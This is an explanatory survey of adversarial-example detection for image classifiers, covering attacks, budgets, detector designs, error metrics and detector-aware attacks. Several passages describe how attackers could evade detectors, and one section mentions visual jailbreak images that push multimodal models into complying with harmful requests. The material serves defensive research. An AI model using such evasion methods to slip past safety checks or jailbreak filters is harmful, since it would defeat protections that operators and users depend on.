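# Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Auxiliary Classifiers and Model Representations

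## What is an adversarial input, and what does a separate detector do?

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the textbook example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a network that names the object in a picture, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When they shifted every pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with high confidence. An adversarial detector is a separate component that runs alongside such a network and scores each input for signs of tampering, leaving the network unchanged.

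The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. NIST classes it among evasion attacks, which target a trained model in use, unlike poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep image classifiers have the same weakness, and coined the usual name, "adversarial examples".

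### From pixels to a wrong prediction

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The image enters as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. The textbook formula, given for instance by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, is

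$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma(W^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

The vector $h^{(l)}$ at an intermediate layer is the input's hidden representation there. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the network predicts the first class. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities, so a detector that takes the logits as input can use their overall level, which softmax discards.

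Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in its cleanest form. Take an image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$. Another image $x'$ is adversarial for that network at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k Z_k(x') \neq c, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

Under this definition, the prediction changes, the distance between the two images stays within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and every pixel value remains legal. The definition refers to a particular network, so the same $x'$ may be adversarial for one classifier and harmless to another. It also does not depend on what $x'$ really shows. Researchers therefore pick $\varepsilon$ small enough that the true label of $x'$ should still be $c$, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*,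 their paper on a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple arithmetic explanation for why a tiny change can be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.05$, the score moves by about 4.8, which would overturn the lead of 2 in the example above. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast in handwritten digits. Under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the images, about half were still classified correctly, whereas carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

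Not everyone accepts the linear account. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, note that Tanay and Griffin constructed image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. For detection, this dispute matters less than whether adversarial changes are regular enough for a second network to learn to spot them, which Metzen and colleagues set out to test.

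### Budgets and the attacks that spend them

Most papers define the attacker's budget with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under the common L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a pixel value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other value in the image by as much at the same time. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change only one value by half the brightness range, or change all 3,072 values of a small image by a little over 2 steps each. Changing every value of that image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so the two budgets allow quite different attacks.

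For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Detection studies do not always use these budgets. One of the most recent uses an L2 limit of 3.0, six times the RobustBench figure. A larger budget can also make an attack easier to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and changes images so much that even simple detectors catch it almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success are much harder to detect. A detection result is therefore almost meaningless unless the attack and budget are reported with it.

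Six attacks come up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, in whichever direction raises the network's error.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the result within the budget.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, does much the same but usually from a random starting point, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.
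- DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and pushes the image just across it.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, or CW, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, with a setting for how decisively the wrong class must win.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks, two of them self-tuning versions of PGD known as APGD.

These differences affect detection. FGSM and PGD tend to use the whole budget, and they can make a network assign wrong labels with very high confidence. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make a network misclassify 87% of test images, with an average confidence of about 97% in the wrong labels. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters the image less, but the wrong label wins only narrowly. A detector that looks for low confidence therefore has a better chance against DeepFool than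 against PGD.

Most of these attacks need the network's gradients, which show how changing each pixel would change the output, and computing them requires the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can still craft the input on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and gave them to another with fewer units per layer, which misclassified 20% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in the second network.

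### The detector's place beside the network

Metzen and colleagues built an early example of a separate detector. They trained an image classifier in the ordinary way, froze its weights, and attached a small second network whose output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The frozen classifier is the protected network, and the attached network is the detector. Designers must decide separately what the system does when the detector flags an input. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the simplest rule, which is to return the protected network's prediction if the detector accepts the input and refuse to answer otherwise. A refused image might go to a human moderator, or a refused face scan might trigger a second identity check, but the system does not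 provide a corrected label.

A detector can draw its evidence from four sources. It can use the input itself, which a separate classifier can check for traces of tampering without using the protected network. It can use the network's hidden layers, as in the design of Metzen and colleagues. It can use the logits or probabilities, and the oldest method of this kind flags inputs whose top probability is unusually low. Finally, it can compare the network's output with that of other models. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second classifier, the verifier, and computes the score as one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the protected network has chosen.

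Older surveys group detectors differently. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) divides them first by whether they are trained on examples of attacks, and then by technique. That distinction also matters, and both kinds of detector occur within each of the four sources of evidence. But sorting by evidence has a practical advantage, because it shows what access a detector needs. A detector built on hidden representations requires access to the model's internals and is tied to that model's architecture. *GraphRectify* (2026) is an attempt to reduce this dependence by moving a detector from one network to another. Some detectors need only logits or probabilities, if the service returns them. A detector that works from the image alone needs nothing from the protected network. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via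 CLIP* (2026) aims for this independence by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

### Why not simply train a sturdier network?

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. This helps somewhat, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, meaning those nobody has tampered with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. Relative to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, they lost an average of 3.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity attacks still averaged only 53% accuracy under attack.

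Some operators cannot retrain their classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe driving systems, content moderation and face recognition in which the classifier is fixed once deployed. A detector suits these systems because it does not change the predictions it lets through. A detector may still require some training, however. In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) describe a detector that they say needs no architectural changes or adversarial retraining, but their method does require fine-tuning an image encoder on clean images.

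The claim that clean accuracy survives also needs a qualification. A detector changes no labels, but it refuses some clean inputs, many of which the classifier would have labeled correctly. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier study, the protected network classified 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the verifier, which they had hardened with adversarial training, classified only 85.7% correctly. Users never see the verifier's labels, so its lower accuracy affects them through refusals, which occurred for 5.6% of clean images.

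### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. Suppose a detector gives these scores to five clean images and five adversarial ones, all five of which fool the protected network:

| Inputs | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |

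At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four of the five adversarial images and one of the five clean ones. Its detection rate (also called the true-positive rate) is therefore 80%, and its false-positive rate is 20%. The bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector accepts, is the remaining 20%. At 0.65, the detector flags no clean images but misses a second adversarial one. At 0.25, it flags all five adversarial images but also two of the clean ones.

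AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. The table gives 25 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for chance.

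AUC can overstate how useful a detector is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In one of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10, a detector with an AUC of 0.79 caught only 39% of adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%. Low false-positive rates like these are the ones that matter in deployment. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images. This keeps the false-positive rate near 5% and requires no adversarial data. Even 5% may be too high where attacks are rare. At that rate, if one input in a thousand is adversarial and the detector catches 90% of attacks, fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms will be real.

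Aldahdooh and colleagues include only attacks that succeed against the protected network in the denominator of the detection rate, since an altered image that the network still classifies correctly does no harm. For a network on its own, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For the network and detector together, the equivalent is robust accuracy with detection. An input counts as a success if the system classifies the clean version correctly and, for every allowed perturbation, either classifies the result correctly or rejects it.

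### What the attacker knows

None of these numbers means much until one knows whom the detector was up against. A fixed attack targets the protected network alone and ignores the detector. A detector-aware attack, which much of the literature calls adaptive, tries to fool both. Metzen and colleagues drew the distinction under the names "static" and "dynamic" adversary, and wrote the second as a weighted sum for the attacker to maximise:

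$$(1-\sigma)\, J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x', 1).$$

Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the network's error with respect to the true label $y$, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's error when the correct output is "adversarial". The weight $\sigma$, which is unrelated to the nonlinear function above, ranges from 0 to 1. When $\sigma = 0$, the detector's error term disappears and the attack is a fixed one. For values between 0 and 1, the attack searches for an image that the network misclassifies and the detector classifies as non-adversarial.

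Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a middle case in which the attacker knows the type of detector in use but has no access to it or its training data, and so must estimate how it behaves.

NIST defends the assumption that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector as a worst-case test. Past failures support this approach, since researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests and then seen stronger attacks break them. Many detectors that did well against fixed attacks failed once the attacker took their scores into account. Full access may be unrealistic in practice, because, as Metzen and colleagues note, a service often has to show users its classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output internal. Even so, the sender can see when an input is refused, and attacks developed on another model can transfer to the target without access to its weights.

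## Can an attack be recognised from the image alone?

A detector that uses only the image, without looking inside the protected network, must detect changes too small for a person to notice, with no original to compare against. It can look for patterns that attacks leave and cameras do not. FGSM, for example, adds something like a thin layer of static, which stands out in the smooth areas, such as sky, that photographs usually contain.

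### A second classifier trained on attacked images

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) tried the most direct approach in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They trained an ordinary image classifier and used FGSM, or a close variant, to make adversarial copies of its training and test images. They then trained a separate network, the detector, to distinguish the clean training images from the adversarial copies. The detector needs the first classifier only as a source of training data. On handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers and CIFAR-10, it classified at least 99% of clean and adversarial test images correctly. The attack had cut the first classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 15%.

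The detector did much worse when the attack differed from the one in its training data. For CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues trained it on FGSM images with ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly under 8/255, and then varied ε at test time:

| ε of the test attack | Share of altered images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

An attacker can therefore evade this detector by using a weaker attack, as long as it still fools the classifier. Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the images at 0.01 still fooled the classifier, so some of those the detector missed may have been harmless. Across their experiments, the detector caught either nearly all of an attack's images or nearly none.

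Changing the method of attack had a similar effect. A detector trained on FGSM images did badly on images from JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels one at a time, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds raised accuracy above 99% on both, but the defender has to know in advance which attacks to include.

Gong and colleagues tried a detector-aware attack. They took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again to get them past the detector. The detector still flagged all of them, along with nearly all clean images altered in the same way. This was a weak test because another gradient-sign step probably just adds more of the noise that the detector had learned to recognise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner later defeated the detector with a stronger attack and found high false-positive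 rates on CIFAR-10.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier instead. They attacked a digit classifier, then trained a new one with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for adversarial images. The new network has to replace the old one, so an operator whose classifier is fixed can't use this method. Accuracy on clean digits also fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the new network classified about 0.5% of clean digits as adversarial.

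The new network put more than 99% of FGSM images and 84% of JSMA images in the eleventh class. When Grosse and colleagues trained it on FGSM images alone, it caught only 10% of JSMA images. When they trained it on JSMA images alone, it caught between 77% and more than 99% of FGSM images, depending on ε. The classifier and detector are one network, so an attack computed on it has to account for both, and Grosse and colleagues steered their JSMA attack away from the adversarial class. They concede in a footnote that later work broke the method with optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation.

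The same paper contains a test that does leave the classifier alone, but it works on batches of inputs. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart two sets of data are:

$$\text{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B \right).$$

The test searches a chosen family of functions for the function whose average over one set of images most exceeds its average over another. It distinguished 50 FGSM digits from clean training data in all 200 trials, but needed 100 digits to do the same for JSMA. Mixing many clean images into a batch makes the attack harder to detect, and the test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial.

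### Filtering out the picture to see the noise

A network trained on ordinary colour images has to find a faint disturbance beneath the much stronger signal of the picture itself. In *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021) suppress the picture first. They began by measuring total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It averaged 342 for clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 375 for images attacked with BIM, 424 for PGD and 483 for FGSM. Total variation alone would make a poor detector, since a clean photograph of grass can easily have a higher value than an attacked photograph of sky, but the differences in the averages are a reason to look at how each pixel relates to its neighbours.

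To detect attacks from the image alone, Gao and colleagues borrowed filters from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Such a filter estimates a pixel from the pixels around it and keeps only the error. If three neighbouring pixels have values of 100, 101 and 102, the outer two average 101, so the error in the middle is 0. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could raise the middle value by 8 and lower its neighbours by 8, giving 92, 109 and 94. The outer two then average 93, and the error is 16. The filter therefore removes most of the smooth parts of the picture and amplifies the attack's noise.

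The detector has two branches of convolutional layers with the same structure but separate weights. One receives the colour image, and the other receives the output of three fixed noise filters. A pooling step combines the two sets of features while keeping track of where in the image they occur together, and a small network classifies the image as "clean" or "adversarial".

Gao and colleagues trained this detector on PGD images at 8/255. On ten classes from ImageNet, it caught between 94% and 100% of the images from each of five attacks, four of which it had not been trained on. Training on PGD images worked best. A detector trained on BIM images caught only about 70% of the images from each of the five attacks, including BIM.

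They also lowered the budget at test time, as Gong and colleagues had done. For PGD images at 2/255, a quarter of the training budget, the colour branch alone caught 31% and the noise branch alone caught 89%. The two together caught 70%, so adding the colour branch lowered detection at this budget. The noise filters seem to repair a good part of the weakness that Gong and colleagues found, but they also produce false positives. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate, but the noise branch's AUC on these images was 0.826, which means it must flag at least 7% of clean images to catch 89% of the attacked ones.

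Gao and colleagues stress that an image-based detector can protect any classifier. To show this, they compared theirs with a detector like the one Metzen and colleagues built, which read the hidden layers of the network VGG16. The layer-based detector caught 91% of PGD images made against VGG16, but only 11% to 12% of those made against three other networks. The image-based detector caught at least 98% of the PGD images in every case. The comparison is a little unfair, because an image aimed at another network may hardly disturb VGG16's layers.

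Even so, the detector's results depended on which network the attacker had targeted. For images made against InceptionV3, it caught 71% of FGSM attacks and 51% of BIM attacks. Its AUC for BIM was 0.58, not far above chance. Even if a detector doesn't use the protected network, its results can depend on that network because attacks on different networks leave different noise in the image.

In the paper's "white-box" tests, the attacker has full access to the classifier used in training the detector but does not try to fool the detector itself. Gao and colleagues did not test any attack that tried to fool the detector, though the term "white-box" could suggest that they did.

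A much simpler detector helps show how such an attack might work. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, computes how sharply brightness changes across an image, without any training. On a standard test photograph of peppers, FGSM at 16/255 raised this statistic to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to about twice the clean value. A smooth disturbance of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%. This evidence comes from only one photograph, and Corbino's abstract does not claim that the smooth disturbance fooled the classifier. Still, it suggests that a detector-aware attacker would look for changes that vary gradually across the image.

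### Fifty-one measurements of an image

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, replace learned features with a fixed list of 51 numbers, partly so that a person can check what the detector relies on:

- Nine numbers describe frequencies. A Fourier transform separates slow changes in brightness across the image from rapid ones, and these numbers record how the energy divides between low, middle and high frequencies.
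- Another 39 describe gradients, which here means changes in brightness from pixel to pixel and has nothing to do with the gradients of a network. They include a 36-part histogram of the directions in which brightness changes.
- Two describe the density of edges and the average response to a set of texture filters.
- The last is an MMD score for how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

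A small classifier then makes the decision. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a neural network with two small hidden layers, and an XGBoost model that combines 100 decision trees. These classifiers have 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, compared with about a million in a typical deep detector. The XGBoost model relied most on the frequency measurements, especially the share of energy in the middle band.

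When training and test images came from the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%. The results on unseen attacks are more informative. XGBoost trained on PGD images classified 91.6% of images correctly when tested on CW, but its AUC was 0.998. This suggests that it still scored nearly all adversarial images above clean ones, but that the threshold learned from PGD was wrong for CW. This failure is much milder than the one Gong and colleagues found, because an operator can set the threshold using clean images. With an AUC of 0.998, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images must catch at least 96% of adversarial ones.

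The lowest accuracy on an unseen attack was 86.2%, for the small neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, but also report results for detectors trained on it.

Yang and colleagues also tested visual jailbreak images, which an attacker alters so that a model that accepts both pictures and text will comply with a harmful request. These attacks aim to change the model's behaviour and need not produce a wrong label. The detector's accuracy was 86.8% at a budget of 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. Even the smallest budget is twice the usual 8/255, so we can infer little from these results about subtler jailbreaks. The researchers describe the detector as already trained but also divided the jailbreak images into training and test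 sets, so it is unclear whether the detector had seen this kind of attack before.

FeatureLens comes with a mathematical argument that clean and adversarial images are separable. Write $\phi(x)$ for the 51 measurements of an image, $\delta_1$ for the change that an attack causes in high-frequency energy and $\delta_2$ for the change in the entropy of the gradients. The theorem states that

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2^2 \ge \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2.$$

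This inequality holds only because the two quantities on the right are among the 51 measurements that make up the distance on the left. It puts no lower limit on either quantity, so an attack that leaves both unchanged would also satisfy it. The second theorem is that a linear classifier can separate the two images if the shift is larger than the normal variation among clean images, but whether attacks cause a shift that large is the point in dispute. Only an experiment could show whether an attacker can fool a classifier while keeping the 51 numbers in their normal range, and Yang and colleagues did not run a detector-aware attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* makes the same objection to empirical detectors in general.

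### Asking CLIP whether a picture looks tampered with

Most of the detectors so far were trained on attacked images. A4D, which Krakover, Levi and colleagues describe in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, needs only clean images because it relies mostly on an existing model, CLIP.

That model, CLIP, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two kinds of embedding have the same length. CLIP's developers trained the encoders on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, so that a picture and its own text would end up with embeddings pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

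$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $a$ is the picture's embedding and $b$ is the text's.

A user classifies a photograph with CLIP by writing a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training for the new classes.

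One might expect a model trained on descriptions to ignore invisible noise. Krakover and colleagues found that it does not. Small attacks shift an image's embedding measurably, and the shift grows with the budget. A4D turns this into a score in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes the embedding of the incoming image.
2. The detector computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and those of ten fixed sentences, among them "An image with noise", "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image that contains tampering". The result is ten numbers, $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$.
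3. It standardises each number using 200 clean images from the same dataset: $\tilde{u}_j = (u_j - \mu_j)/s_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean images' similarities to sentence $j$. If clean images average 0.20 for a sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.23 gets a 3.
4. It combines the ten results into one score, $s = \sum_j v_j \tilde{u}_j$. The weights $v_j$ are the first principal component of the clean images' standardised similarities, which is the direction in which the 200 images differ most from one another.

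There is no obvious reason why attacks should push images in the direction in which clean images differ most. The justification is mainly empirical, and the gain is small. In one comparison, the principal component gave an average AUC of 0.925, while a version based on simple averaging gave 0.910. Most of the performance seems to come from the choice of sentences.

That choice weakens the claim that A4D needs no knowledge of attacks. Krakover and colleagues picked the sentences by hand, based on their performance on a validation set. "A noisy image" was useless against every attack, though it means almost the same as "An image with noise". They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the similarities. For one classifier, DeiT-Small, the published test results are identical to those from this selection stage, so they are not independent evidence.

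They tested A4D on images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, that they had attacked using four different classifiers. The budget was 8/255 for every attack that takes one. Square, the one attack here that needs no gradients, works by random search. The AUCs were:

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
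| PGD | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| AutoAttack | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| BIM | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| Square | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CW | 0.780 | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| DeepFool | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.635 |

CW and DeepFool are the hardest attacks for every classifier to recognise. Krakover and colleagues' explanation is that FGSM, PGD, BIM and AutoAttack add something close to random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive, while CW and DeepFool mostly alter pixels along existing edges, where a small change looks like ordinary detail. To check this, they extracted the edges from each image and from the change made to it, and found that the two matched more closely for CW and DeepFool than for the other attacks.

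The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. CW and DeepFool also search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so there is less to detect. A comparison of seven attacks cannot separate the effect of the change's shape from the effect of its size.

The pattern is the reverse of the one for detectors that look for low confidence, and it also shows what CLIP adds to a plain noise measurement. A wavelet-based noise estimate reached AUCs of at least 0.94 on FGSM for all four classifiers, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on CW and DeepFool, which is about chance.

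These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, whose 51 measurements separated CW images from clean ones almost perfectly. The two groups may have prepared their images differently or used different settings for the size of CW's changes, and either difference could explain much of the gap. Until both detectors are tested on the same attacked images, it would be rash to conclude that image-only detectors can reliably detect CW.

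Krakover and colleagues did not test a detector-aware attack either. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does test one, against a detector that reads the responses of CLIP-style models. To evade A4D, an attacker could compute gradients through all four of its steps, since CLIP's weights are public and the rest is simple arithmetic. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) and *ATAC* (2025), which both propose defences for CLIP, describe it as highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The attacker would still have to fool both CLIP and the protected network with the same small change.

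## What do the protected network's hidden layers reveal to a trained detector?

Adversarial perturbations can be hard to measure in an image. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, cite a finding by Xie and colleagues that these perturbations grow as they pass through a deep network, until they amount to obvious noise in the hidden representations. Adversarial inputs may therefore be easier to detect from those representations than from pixels, provided the detector's designer has access to the network's internals.

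### A small network attached to a frozen one

Metzen and colleagues set out the basic recipe in 2017:

1. Train the classifier on clean images in the usual way. Theirs was a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, and it classified 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly.
2. Pick one attack and use it to make one adversarial copy of every training image. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1.
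3. Freeze the classifier's weights and attach the detector, a small convolutional network, to one hidden layer. Its output $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that image $x$ is adversarial.
4. Train the detector alone to minimise the cross-entropy, which for $N$ images $x_i$ and their copies $x_i'$ is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\big(1-p(x_i)\big) + \ln p(x_i')\Big].$$

The cross-entropy is large for confident mistakes. If the detector outputs 0.1 for a clean image, that image adds about 0.11 to the sum, but an adversarial copy that gets the same output adds 2.3.

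The tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 1 to 4 brightness steps out of 255, at most half the 8 steps that are common now. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. FGSM gave the attacker the worst trade-off between fooling the classifier and escaping detection, and DeepFool gave one of the best.

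These results are good for changes that nobody can see, but less good for an operator than they sound. A detector with 90% accuracy on an even mix of clean and adversarial inputs could have a false-positive rate as high as 20%. The figures also count adversarial copies that failed to fool the classifier.

### Weak attacks make better training data, up to a point

A detector trained on a large ε did badly on small ones, while a detector trained on a small ε worked reasonably well on larger ones. A cut-off on a single measurement would behave the same way. Suppose a measurement of a hidden layer is near 0 for clean images, 1 for a weak attack and 4 for a strong one. A detector trained on the strong attack can put its cut-off at 2, which separates its training data perfectly but misses the weak attack. A detector trained on the weak attack has to put its cut-off below 1, so it catches both.

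Detectors also transferred unevenly between types of attack. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on BIM worked well on FGSM, which is weaker, but those trained on FGSM did not work well on BIM. Detectors trained on BIM also did fairly well on DeepFool, while those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with VGG16 as the classifier. This time, DeepFool was good training data. A detector trained on its L-infinity version classified between 81% and 91% of images correctly for each of five attacks, whereas one trained on FGSM ranged from 89% on FGSM itself to 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. So a defender can't assume that the attack that generalised best on one dataset will do so on another.

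When Metzen and colleagues trained and tested a detector on the same attack, its accuracy was at least 85% in every case except an L2 version of BIM with ε = 400, where it stayed at chance. For a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, that budget allows a typical change of about one brightness step per value. Yet a detector trained on the same attack at ε = 1,200 classified 78% of the images at ε = 400 correctly. The hidden layer therefore contained evidence of the weaker attack, but the detector trained on that attack had not learned to use it. Training on the weakest attack available makes sense only if the detector can learn from it.

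### Attacks that take the detector into account

All of these were fixed attacks. For the detector-aware attack, Metzen and colleagues changed BIM so that each step moves a pixel value by

$$\alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,s_{\text{cls}} + \sigma\, s_{\text{det}}\big],$$

where $s_{\text{cls}}$ is +1 or −1, whichever raises the classifier's error, and $s_{\text{det}}$ is the same for the detector's error. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 of a brightness step and allowed a total change of 1. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the value moves by 0.25 where the two signs agree and by only 0.10 where they disagree. For any $\sigma$ below 0.5, then, every step still goes in the direction that harms the classifier, and the detector only affects its length.

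At $\sigma$ = 0.3 and 0.4, this reduced the detector's accuracy to close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector against the new attack. They attacked about half the images in each training batch, using the detector's current weights and a random $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, so the attack kept changing as the detector improved. The retrained detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ they tried, counting only adversarial images that fooled the classifier. This is an improvement, but 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%. The result is also weak evidence about informed attackers in general, because they tested the detector on the kind of attack it had trained on.

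### Which layer should the detector read?

Metzen and colleagues detected FGSM and BIM attacks best from a middle layer, which already represents fairly abstract features but still has the image's full spatial resolution. They detected DeepFool attacks best from the deepest position they tried.

Sivamani and colleagues avoided choosing by attaching four detectors, which they call observer networks, at four depths of an 18-layer ResNet. The system flags an image if at least two of the four do. These are the percentages of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught:

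| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 89.0 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| Second | 94.4 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 84.5 |
| Third | 94.0 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Deepest | 95.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
| At least two of four | 97.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 94.2 |

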